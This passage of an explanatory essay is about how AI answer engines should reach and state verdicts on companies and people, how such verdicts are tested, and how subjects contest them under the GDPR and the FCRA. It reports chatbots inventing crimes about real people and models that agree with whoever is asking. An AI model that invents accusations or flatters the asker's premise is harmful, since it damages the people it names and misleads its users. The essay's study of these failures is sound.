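The engine should also state the standard behind its evaluation. Harrow's 41 complaints on 300,000 parcels come to about one for every 7,300. If the consumer office had also published an average for couriers of one in 10,000, an average firm of Harrow's size would get 30 complaints, and Harrow would be about 37% above average. That would make Harrow unreliable if the standard is "worse than average" but not if it is "twice as bad as average". Even the judgment that Harrow is worse than average would be uncertain, because an average firm would get 41 or more complaints by chance in roughly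 one year out of 30, and more often when complaints cluster, as they do when a van breaks down with 20 parcels in it. If the sources give no average, as with the four pages about Harrow, the engine should say so.

Informed people will differ on the weighting, and the engine should report who differs about what. A freight manager may not mind late parcels, while a customer who sends medicines may. "Opinions vary" leaves this out, and "experts disagree" is false if no expert has looked. Zhou and colleagues recommend that at least two human auditors label each case without seeing each other's decisions, and that the published agreement rate come from those original labels, before any differences are settled. The same practice suits disagreement about verdicts.

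An answer to "Is Harrow Freight a scam?" might read: "The Eastmere Gazette reports that the regional consumer office logged 41 complaints last year, mostly about late parcels, against a courier called Harrow. This is probably Harrow Freight, but a nearby firm has a similar name. Harrow Freight says it carries 300,000 parcels a year, which would mean about one complaint for every 7,300 parcels. I found no complaint figures for other couriers, and no report that a court or regulator has found fraud." This takes about 15 seconds to read, and a customer or the company's owner could check every sentence.

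### When is a verdict worth stating?

That answer contains no verdict, and sometimes a reader needs one. Let *p* be the chance that an adverse verdict is right, *B* the benefit of stating it when it is right, and *H* the harm of stating it when it is wrong. Stating it brings *pB* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*H*, so it is worth stating only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

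If a false verdict does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. With *p* at 0.76, the engine should report the grounds and withhold the verdict. Even 0.76 overstates the probability that the verdict is true, since it covers only the chance that the complaints are real and concern the right firm. If the verdict also depends on the firm's own figure of 300,000 parcels, and the engine gives that figure a 0.9 chance of being accurate, *p* falls to about 0.68.

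The result depends heavily on the ratio of harm to benefit. The last column of the table assumes that the engine has matched a licence number, which makes it 99% likely to have the right firm and raises *p* to 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94.

| Harm of a false verdict, relative to the benefit of a true one | Threshold | Verdict at *p* = 0.76 | Verdict at *p* = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | State | State |
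| 2 times | 0.67 | State | State |
| 3 times | 0.75 | State | State |
| 4 times | 0.80 | Withhold | State |
| 9 times | 0.90 | Withhold | State |
| 19 times | 0.95 | Withhold | Withhold |

Matching the licence number raises *p* more than any amount of checking the complaints. If the engine were certain that the complaints were real but only 0.8 confident of the firm's identity, *p* would be 0.8, which doesn't exceed the threshold at four times.

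No one can measure *H* and *B* exactly, and a provider that picked its own ratio could justify nearly anything, but rough values are enough to separate the cases. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a ratio of ten and a threshold of 0.91. "Scam" accuses the firm of a crime, so its threshold should be somewhere near that, while the threshold for "often late" should be much lower. The user's situation also matters. Someone about to pay a stranger £20,000 in advance gains far more from a true warning than someone sending a birthday card, so the same evidence may justify warning the first and not the second. The number of readers matters less, because it multiplies both *H* and *B*, unless the harm grows faster than the audience, as when a firm that could survive losing a tenth of its customers loses all of them.

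The formula compares giving a verdict with saying nothing, but the engine can also report the grounds alone, which gives readers much of the benefit and so raises the threshold for adding a verdict. Suppose the full verdict brings a benefit of 1 if it is right and a harm of 4 if it is wrong, while the grounds alone bring a benefit of 0.75 if they are right and a harm of 1 if they are wrong. Adding the verdict then brings an extra benefit of 0.25 and an extra harm of 3, so the threshold for adding it is 3/3.25, or 0.92. A reader who can follow the grounds will rarely gain enough from the verdict to justify adding it.

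The grounds for an evaluation have a separate threshold. With a benefit of 0.75 and a harm of 1, it is 1/1.75, or about 0.57. The chance that the complaints were about Harrow Freight was 0.76, which is above the threshold. If that chance had been 0.5, the engine should have left the complaints out, even if they were true of another company.

Developers can build such a threshold into testing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess partly because the standard tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a target of 0.8 the deduction is 4 points, matching the 4-to-1 ratio of harm to benefit in the Harrow example, because the deduction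 formula is the threshold formula rearranged.

There is some evidence that models can withhold a judgment when a text doesn't support one. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Some of the benchmark's questions can't be answered from the text, such as which of two book club organizers, one aged 78 and one 22, was forgetful. The model got all of these right by answering that nobody could know. When the text did contain the answer, it got 89.9% right. An answer engine has a harder task, because it reads pages full of accusations and has to notice that they don't establish an answer.

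### Tests that need no right answer

Even without an answer key for verdicts, a tester can catch an engine contradicting itself.

Repeating a question is the simplest test. If an engine calls Harrow Freight reliable in 60 of 100 runs and unreliable in 40, at least 40 of the answers are wrong, whether or not Harrow is reliable. This gives a minimum error rate without an expert, but it needs a margin for chance. With 100 runs, the true share of "reliable" answers could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. In Sielinski's citation samples of 200 queries, chance could usually explain differences of less than five to seven percentage points, and a tester who compares how an engine treats two firms should expect a similar margin.

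A tester can catch an engine that agrees with whoever is asking by also asking the opposite question. For example, the tester asks "Is Harrow Freight a scam?" and, separately, "Is Harrow Freight trustworthy?" Answering yes to both is contradictory, but answering no to both is not, because a firm can be honest but incompetent. Closer opposites, such as "reliable" and "unreliable", avoid this problem. Answer engines are likely to do badly on this test because the wording of a question also affects which pages they retrieve.

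In the third kind of test, the tester changes the name and keeps everything else the same. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives an example in which a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem under the names Mike and Maria. A model that gives Mike 5 points and Maria 4.5 has broken the rules. For an answer engine, only the provider can run this test properly, because searching for a different name retrieves different pages. The provider would have to freeze the retrieved pages, replace "Harrow Freight" in them with the name of a national courier, and have the model write the answer again. If the verdict changes, the pages don't explain the change, so someone should investigate. The change isn't always a fault, since the model may have learned something relevant about the national courier in training.

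An engine that answered "reviews are mixed" about every firm would pass all of these tests, so testers also have to change evidence that should affect the verdict. If they edit the number of complaints from 41 to 4, or to 4,100, and the verdict stays the same, the engine did not base its verdict on that number.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have tested

Providers already run tests of this kind for politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same sort of request from opposite sides, such as persuasive essays for the Democrats' and the Republicans' health policies. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and evidence for both sides. It also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

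Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their public system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably change the result.

Readers may suspect bias when a Claude model grades Claude models, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's 66% is therefore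 the least certain of the six scores. The top four scores are too close to rank.

Anthropic has kept using the test. Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% this year, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1%. Anthropic attributes the gain to fairer handling of requests for humorous stories and for persuasion. The test will soon be unable to distinguish between good models, because they score above 95%.

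Two one-sided answers can also form an even-handed pair. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, yet only 46% of its answers acknowledged an opposing view. That is reasonable when users ask for persuasive essays. But suppose one customer asks why people avoid Harrow Freight, another asks why people like it, and each gets a one-sided answer. The pair is balanced, but both customers have the wrong idea. Each reader sees only one answer, so a test for verdicts on companies and people would also have to grade each answer on its own.

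OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades single answers. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. It used GPT-5 to grade each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

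The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused little trouble, while charged ones produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so that figure is a poor guide to how often political answers are biased. ChatGPT was also handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, so 0.01% would be about 250,000 answers daily.

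OpenAI left web search out of this evaluation because retrieval and source selection are separate systems, but they are a large part of an answer engine. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the American midterms, calls the company a leader in such evaluations and refers to the 2025 one without giving newer scores.

Outsiders who measure differently get different results. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and a small change to the prompt produced answers that more users trusted. *AI’s Political Architecture*, from freesystems, reports that Americans rated Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing of any model's, though Grok had come second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. A study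 that measured errors rather than users' perceptions found that four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or sourcing 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

None of this covers couriers or journalists, but the OpenAI design would transfer easily. A tester could write five questions about each of 100 firms, ranging from "Why does Harrow Freight rob its customers?" to "Why is Harrow Freight so much better than the rest?", and check how much the answers change. The facts about Harrow are the same whatever the customer's mood, so the answers should describe them the same way.

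### What the published rules ask for

Providers' rules about opinions also deal mostly with politics. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should take no stance on moral questions such as euthanasia, though it should call slavery wrong. On sensitive or controversial topics, it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a specific source. If this rule applied to Harrow Freight, an answer engine could use "dubious" only when attributing it to a named source. But the rules don't specify whether a small courier is a sensitive topic.

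In the closest example, the model is asked whether to buy Acme stock. It should decline to give a recommendation, then offer to go through the analysts' reports and the case for and against buying. Declining without offering that help breaks the rules. The answer about Harrow Freight above takes roughly the same approach to a supplier.

Nobody can switch off some of these rules, including the duty to apply the same standards to similar cases, as in the example of Mike and Maria. The objective point of view is only a default, which a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's model can generally replace. A business that makes a supplier-screening tool, for example, could instruct the model to assume the worst about every small firm without breaking the objectivity rule. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI doesn't allow third parties to introduce such slants.

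In August 2026 OpenAI revised the Model Spec, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* the new version clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why does Harrow Freight cheat its customers?" contains such a premise. OpenAI has also released tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, which give people outside the company a way to compare the rules with the models' behavior.

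Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to describe each side's view so that its supporters would recognize it. Businesses that build on Claude need not follow these rules. Beyond politics, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated, which includes not conveying more or less confidence than it has.

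The US government also has rules for the models it buys. Under a July 2025 executive order against "woke" AI in government, these models should be truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They should also be ideologically neutral, so developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgments that the user can't see. For months it was unclear how companies could comply, as Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to obtain usage policies, model descriptions and similar documents from vendors, along with a way for users to report bad outputs. The order is aimed at ideology, but its clause on uncertainty applies more widely. If a federal purchasing officer asks a model whether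 Harrow Freight is a risky supplier, the answer should, under that clause, mention that the evidence might concern another firm.

### Hedging, balance and neutrality

Many hedges are too vague to help readers. "Harrow Freight may be unreliable" is compatible with any set of facts, and a standing notice that AI can make mistakes, whatever its legal use, doesn't help anyone decide which sentence to doubt. A useful hedge identifies what is uncertain and what would settle it. OpenAI's rules have a good example, in which a user gets dizzy on standing up. Answering "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a violation. The approved answer explains that dizziness has many causes, that this pattern typically comes from a drop in blood pressure on standing, and that a doctor can confirm it. This gives the user a likely answer and a next step. For Harrow Freight, the next step is to compare licence numbers.

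Caution can also harm people. If a firm really is a fraud and the engine holds back at 0.76, some of the people who asked will lose their money. Setting the threshold means weighing this harm against the harm to honest firms, and a provider that worried more about lawsuits than about its users would set it too high. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. Their rule for sources with a stake left 65 of 81 test cases unresolved. A laxer rule, which accepted a "no" as soon as one judgment ruled out a problem, would have settled 50 of them without a logical error. Zhou and colleagues also let an engine add missing context or refer the case to a person, instead of only passing an answer or abstaining. Adding context is usually what a customer needs.

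False balance is the opposite failing. If a court had convicted Harrow Freight's owner of defrauding customers, it would be misleading to write "some call the firm a fraud, while others praise its service", even if both parts were true. Under the OpenAI rules, the model must not present false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, and should give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence. Tests can encourage false balance, because a model that adds "however" to every answer does better on Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives, whether or not there is an opposing view to present. For subjects, being even-handed has to mean applying the same standard to every firm, so a convicted fraudster and an honest courier should receive very different evaluations.

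An answer engine can't be perfectly neutral, because someone always has to choose the sources, the words and the standard. Putting the 41 complaints in the opening sentence is a choice, and so is putting the 300,000 parcels there. But that doesn't make all choices equally slanted. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes looking at why a reader's view shifts. An engine that never changed anyone's mind would have to avoid every good argument. A shift is legitimate if the argument and the evidence caused it, and suspect if the engine left out something important or manipulated the reader.

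That test works well for the courier. If a customer reads about the complaints and books with another firm, the engine was not biased, as long as she also read how many parcels the courier carries and that the complaints may be about Harrow Removals. If learning either fact afterwards would make her choose the courier after all, the answer left out too much.

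## How can the person or company judged contest the answer?

An answer about Harrow Freight appears on one customer's screen at a time, where the firm's owner doesn't see it. If he did, he would notice the missing figure at once. To contest the answer, he has to find it, keep proof of it, get the provider to act, and then check that the accusation no longer appears.

### Finding an answer that other people see

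Providers don't tell people or companies about damaging answers. Wolf River Electric learned only through customer cancellations that Google's Overviews had described a nonexistent lawsuit against it. To find out sooner, a person or company has to repeatedly ask the answer engines about itself and check the answers.

Harrow's owner would list the questions customers ask, some neutral ("What is Harrow Freight like?") and some suspicious ("Is Harrow Freight a scam?"). He would ask each engine every question many times, starting a new conversation each time and staying logged out, because some engines tailor answers to stored information about the user. If 12 of 100 answers to the suspicious question call the firm a scam, the true rate is probably between 7% and 20%. He should count the neutral question separately, because a combined rate would depend on how many times he asked each one.

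The provider's logs, if it keeps them, can show how many customers asked, which sampling can't. A search of the logs for "Harrow Freight" would find every answer that contains the name. Subjects have no general right to see those logs, which hold other people's questions. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest search engines, including Google's, to study risks to society, but a courier can't make such a request. American courts can order disclosure during a lawsuit. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with the users' identities removed. A count of the answers that call one firm a scam would be a much smaller request.

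### Keeping a record

The Munich publishers proved their two Overviews with emails in which one man sent another the text as an attachment, and a later one with a printout of the whole first page of results. Google did not concede that the Overviews had ever appeared. LG München I accepted the evidence, but a court at full trial or an American jury may want more.

A good record includes the date, the exact question, the name of the engine and the complete answer with its links. The owner should also save the linked pages, because they can change. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026) ("What to do when AI says you committed a crime") also advises keeping a link to the conversation if the service can create one. The Taiwanese outlet that published the guide sells reputation services, so it has an interest in worrying its readers, but the advice is sound. In an American lawsuit, a customer's own screenshot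 is stronger evidence than an answer the owner prompted.

### The providers' forms

OpenAI has a form for asking it to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a request may succeed if the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. 報新聞 adds that people without an account can use the form, that anyone making a request has to explain the error and prove who they are, and that OpenAI decides case by case. A successful request changes ChatGPT's answers but not the web pages that contain the information.

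A user can click the "dislike" button under a Google AI Overview, choose to report a problem and add an explanation. Google's Gemini has a similar button and a separate menu item for legal problems, and Google also accepts legal removal requests through a general form. A dislike button is adequate for a minor error, such as a bad recipe, but it doesn't give Harrow's owner a case number, a deadline or a decision with reasons. OpenAI's form covers personal data, which doesn't include a company's reputation.

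A complaint through any channel should address the answer one statement at a time and include a document disproving each false statement. In Munich, Google argued that the publishers' complaint lacked detail, partly because it did not explain why the parent company was affected when the text did not name it. The court found that both companies were identifiable, but another court might be less lenient with a vague complaint.

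### Data protection rights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union legal rights that back up the form. It requires anyone who processes personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. A person can ask for a copy of their data, have inaccurate data corrected, have data erased on certain grounds, and object to its use. The company processing the data has one month to respond, or three in complex cases.

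Those rights also cover opinions to some extent. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. By that reasoning, an answer that calls the Eastmere Gazette's reporter "biased" contains her personal data. But the right to rectification applies only to inaccurate data, and she would struggle to show that "biased" is inaccurate rather than unfair. She can dispute the facts given to support it, such as an invented payment from a rival courier. The GDPR also lets people complete incomplete data with a supplementary statement, so she could add her side. A provider might reply that freedom of expression limits her right to erasure, though in the Munich case that freedom carried little weight when no person had formed the opinion.

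The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tested these rights against OpenAI twice. Its 2024 complaint concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. A wrong birthday harms almost nobody, but it made a good test because OpenAI could not call the date a matter of opinion.

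The other, far more serious complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his sons, and it mixed the story with true details about his family. In March 2025, noyb (2025) asked Norway's data protection authority to enforce the GDPR's accuracy rule. The complaint named OpenAI's American company as the respondent, perhaps to keep the case away from Ireland, whose regulator has taken the lead on complaints about OpenAI since the company set up a subsidiary there in 2024.

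Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counted only one final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch, an Italian fine of €15 million. A court in Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026, but had not yet published its reasons, and the Italian authority could still appeal. Regulators have had more success with pressure than with final decisions. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and let people opt out of having their data used for training.

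One settled case shows what an individual can expect. On 17 June 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used in training. Dissatisfied with the reply, the person complained to the Dutch regulator, and the complaint was passed to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission closed it nearly 23 months after the request, according to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). OpenAI explained that its training data, unlike a search engine, has no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but did not find this person's. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The commission treated the dispute as settled because the complainant did not write again.

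That remedy would have done little for Holmen. Removing his email address from the training data would not stop a model from inventing murders, because the model composed the story from patterns and no document contained it. European regulators disagree about whether a trained model holds personal data at all. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it doesn't, but that people can still exercise their rights over what the system writes. A taskforce of European regulators took the preliminary view in 2024 that warning users about errors does not satisfy the accuracy rule.

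### When a score decides

Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person must usually be able to ask for human intervention, state their point of view and contest the result.

Two rulings of the Court of Justice extended the rule's reach. In December 2023 it ruled on the case of a German who had been refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, had scored them. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have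 had to say.

In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the agency must explain, in a way the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a formula is not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interests against the person's.

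Suppose a landlord asks an answer engine to rate a named applicant's reliability, gets "3 out of 10" and turns the applicant down. This leaves the gap that troubled the court in SCHUFA, because the landlord can't explain the number and the provider didn't make the decision. The provider could argue that, unlike SCHUFA, it doesn't produce scores for landlords to use, and that the ruling concerned a calculated probability. The applicant would also have to show that the landlord relied heavily on the number, and few landlords would write that down. If the rule did apply, the provider could give the kind of explanation the court had in mind by changing one fact at a time in the retrieved pages and reporting which changes moved the score.

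Harrow Freight has none of these rights, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. Its owner could use them for statements about himself. The firm itself is left with defamation and competition law.

### The American model for disputes

Since 1970, the Fair Credit Reporting Act has given people in the United States a detailed procedure for contesting damaging reports about them. In the debate before Congress passed it, one speaker warned that an "unthinking machine" could ruin a person's reputation. The act covers agencies that gather information on people and sell reports about them.

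The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out what happens when somebody disputes an item in their file:

1. Within five business days, the agency tells whoever supplied the item about the dispute.
2. Within 30 days, it reinvestigates free of charge. It can take 15 more if the person sends further information.
3. If the item is false or incomplete, or the agency can't verify it, the agency deletes or corrects it.
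4. The agency keeps reasonable procedures to stop the item from reappearing. It can restore the item only if the supplier certifies it, and must then tell the person.
5. If the dispute remains unresolved, the person can add a statement, which the agency may limit to 100 words. Later reports must include the statement or a fair summary.
6. On request, the agency notifies recipients the person names who got the item in the previous six months, or two years for employers.

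For an answer engine, the most important rule is that the agency must delete what it can't verify. Harrow's owner can't prove that no customer ever lost money, and under this rule he wouldn't have to. An agency may drop a dispute it reasonably finds frivolous, but it must give its reasons.

The Act applies only if three definitions are met. The subject must be a consumer, meaning an individual, so the Act again doesn't cover Harrow Freight. There must be a consumer report, which is any communication by an agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and that someone uses or expects to use in deciding on credit, insurance, a job or certain other matters, such as a tenancy. The agency must be a consumer reporting agency, which regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, for a fee or as a cooperative, to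 supply such reports to others.

A lawsuit is testing whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers AI scores. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed in January 2026, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold AI gathers data on job applicants from their applications, employers and public websites, and rates their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. They say employers often discard low-ranked candidates before a person looks at them. Both women say they never had a chance to see or correct the reports. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold replied that the Act doesn't apply because it makes software that employers use internally to analyze information applicants supply.

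Much therefore depends on where the data came from. If Eightfold only ranks the résumés an employer supplies, it resembles Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, which licenses software that evaluates borrowers. A federal appeals court whose rulings bind the Eightfold judge held in 2019 that licensing this software did not make Fannie Mae a reporting agency. If Eightfold adds data from elsewhere, it looks more like a background checker. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the case for applying the Act gets stronger as a tool moves from sorting facts to generating judgments. A federal agency took a broad view of the Act in 2024 guidance and has since withdrawn that guidance, but the statute has not changed. The suit moved to federal court and was still undecided in October, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026).

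### Vetting a tenant with a chatbot

A general answer engine used to vet a tenant would meet part of the definition. Its answer would bear on the applicant's character and reputation, and the landlord would use it to decide whether to rent. The provider couldn't say, as Eightfold does, that it analyzes only what people submitted themselves, because the engine also fetches web pages. A paid subscription might count as a fee.

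The obstacle is that a company counts as a reporting agency only if it specifically intends to supply consumer reports, as a federal appeals court held in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019). Thomson Reuters sold a database of personal records but made its customers promise not to use it for hiring or credit, and it enforced the promise. OpenAI's terms likewise forbid using output about a person for decisions on matters such as housing and employment. Terms alone may not protect a company, though. In 2012 the people-search site Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle federal charges that it had marketed its profiles to recruiters, even though it had added a notice saying it was not a reporting agency.

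A general engine is probably outside the Act, while a tenant-screening service that uses the same model to look applicants up on the web is probably inside it. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of the service's report must tell the applicant and name the service, but one who relies on a chatbot's answer doesn't have to, so the applicant may never learn that there was anything to contest.

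### What a provider can change

If the provider accepts that its engine has accused the wrong courier, it can correct the answer in several ways, but each is incomplete.

| Correction | What it can fix | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the source page | Errors that the engine copied from that page | Errors that no page contains |
| Block the name | Every statement about the subject | Readers lose true information too, and so does every namesake |
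| Filter the output | A known false claim, however the user asks | New inventions, and wordings the filter misses |
| Edit or retrain the model | False claims the model makes from memory | Errors that come from retrieved pages |
| Attach the subject's reply | One-sided answers, including opinions | The accusation stays |

People and companies can often get a source page corrected, and the engine may pick up the change the next time it searches. Web search can also help when no page has been corrected. ChatGPT stopped telling the story about Holmen, and heise online reports that noyb attributes this to ChatGPT gaining access to the web. But a model that answers without searching could still produce the story. The Munich publishers had no page to fix, because the article that Google cited never mentioned them. Harrow could publish its own page, but one titled "Harrow Freight is not a scam"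 would closely match questions about a scam, and the engine might retrieve it as evidence of a controversy. A page that gives the licence number and states that the firm has no connection with Harrow Removals would be safer.

Blocking names has worked badly as a remedy. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had described as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had exposed. 報新聞 cites a 2024 press report that a newer version described Hood correctly while the old one returned an error. The blocks also affected everyone else with those names. Blocking would hurt companies too, since a courier left out of answers loses customers, as does one described badly.

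Output filtering uses a program outside the model to check each draft that mentions Harrow Freight for the claim that a court convicted the firm of fraud. If the program finds the claim, it removes the sentence or makes the model rewrite the answer. The filter keeps working when the model is replaced, and it needs little computing because it runs only when the firm's name comes up. The claim has to be defined carefully, or the filter will also delete "Harrow Freight was wrongly accused of fraud", and someone has to remove the filter if a court later convicts the firm.

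Correcting the model itself has so far proved unreliable in research. Cohen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing* (2023), changed single facts inside language models and found that the edits often didn't carry over to questions that depended on the changed fact. Placing the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the editing methods. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) edited facts out of a small model and could still recover them in 38% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to forget certain texts kept 21% of that knowledge on average, and 83% after quantization, a routine step that shrinks a model so that it costs less to run.

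Patil's team attacked the models on purpose, which a courier's customers don't do. But a correction could also be lost without an attack, when a provider quantizes its model to make the engine cheaper to run. These experiments also dealt mostly with facts or texts that a model had memorized. If a model composes a false accusation afresh each time, there may be no single place to edit. Nobody appears to have tracked corrected answers in live engines for months to see how many errors came back. The few known cases are mixed. Hood's correction seems to have held in the newer model, while James Keene alleges that false claims about him continued for months after he complained.

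The subject's reply is usually the only fair remedy for an opinion, because a word like "unreliable" contains no factual error to delete. The American statement of up to 100 words is an existing example of such a reply. The provider would store Harrow's reply and add it to the model's input whenever a question concerns the firm, which is the method that did best in Cohen's tests. The model might still shorten the reply or leave it out, so the software should insert it into the answer word for word.

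### Checking that the accusation has stopped

One clean answer from the engine after a correction tells the owner very little. If the engine still repeats the accusation in a fraction *p* of its answers, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula he used to work out how many checks would reveal the accusation. The highest rate still compatible with *n* clean answers, at 95% confidence, is the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For *n* = 300 that is 0.99%, and 3/*n* is a good approximation.

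The table's last column assumes that people ask the engine 50,000 questions about the subject each month. That is a lot for a small courier but plausible for a national brand or a politician.

| Clean answers in a row | Highest rate still plausible | Accusations a month that this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4,750 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

Even if the accusation doesn't appear in 300 fresh answers, it could still be repeated about 500 times a month. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. If the accusation appears once in the 300, the correction is incomplete and the upper limit on the repeat rate rises to about 1.6%.

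The sample also has to resemble real use. Three hundred runs of one question don't show how the engine answers other wordings. The owner should spread the runs over several days, because answers change over time. He should decide in advance what counts as repeating the claim, because an engine that has stopped writing "scam" may start writing "customers question the firm's honesty". He should run the test again after the provider changes the model.

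The provider is much better placed to do all this. It can replay thousands of stored questions about Harrow Freight against the corrected system and scan every live answer afterwards. Telling the subject "we tested 3,000 answers and found no repeat" would give them evidence, unlike a message that the provider has "taken action".

### Who would use an easy complaints system?

Anything that helps Harrow Freight remove a false accusation could also help a fraudster remove a true one. Providers would have little reason to refuse a removal request, since a sentence about a courier earns them almost nothing and a lawsuit over it could be expensive.

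Experience with copyright takedowns supports the worry. American law protects a host from copyright claims if it removes material promptly after a complaint, so hosts tend to remove material before checking whether the complaint is valid. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them automated. About 4% targeted material that plainly didn't match the work in question, and 28% were questionable for other reasons. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, a Harvard database of takedown notices, described more than 30,000 notices in which someone had copied critical news articles to a new site, backdated the copies and then accused the original publishers of infringement.

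Search delisting has gone better in Europe. Since 2014 people there have been able to ask search engines to drop certain results for their name, and the search engine weighs each request against the public's interest. Bertram and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied requests covering 3.2 million web addresses over five years. Google granted less than half. But 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation services, made 16% of the requests. In 2022 the Court of Justice added that someone who claims a page is inaccurate must provide evidence that an important part of it is manifestly wrong.

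Copyright takedown and delisting differ more in how complaints are handled than in how easy they are to make. Copyright law rewards a host for removing material without checking the complaint, while delisting requires a judgment on each request. Making complaints difficult wouldn't stop powerful people and companies from complaining, because they can afford lawyers. Hood gave up his claim against OpenAI mainly because of the cost, whereas Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta ended in a settlement and reportedly a consulting job.

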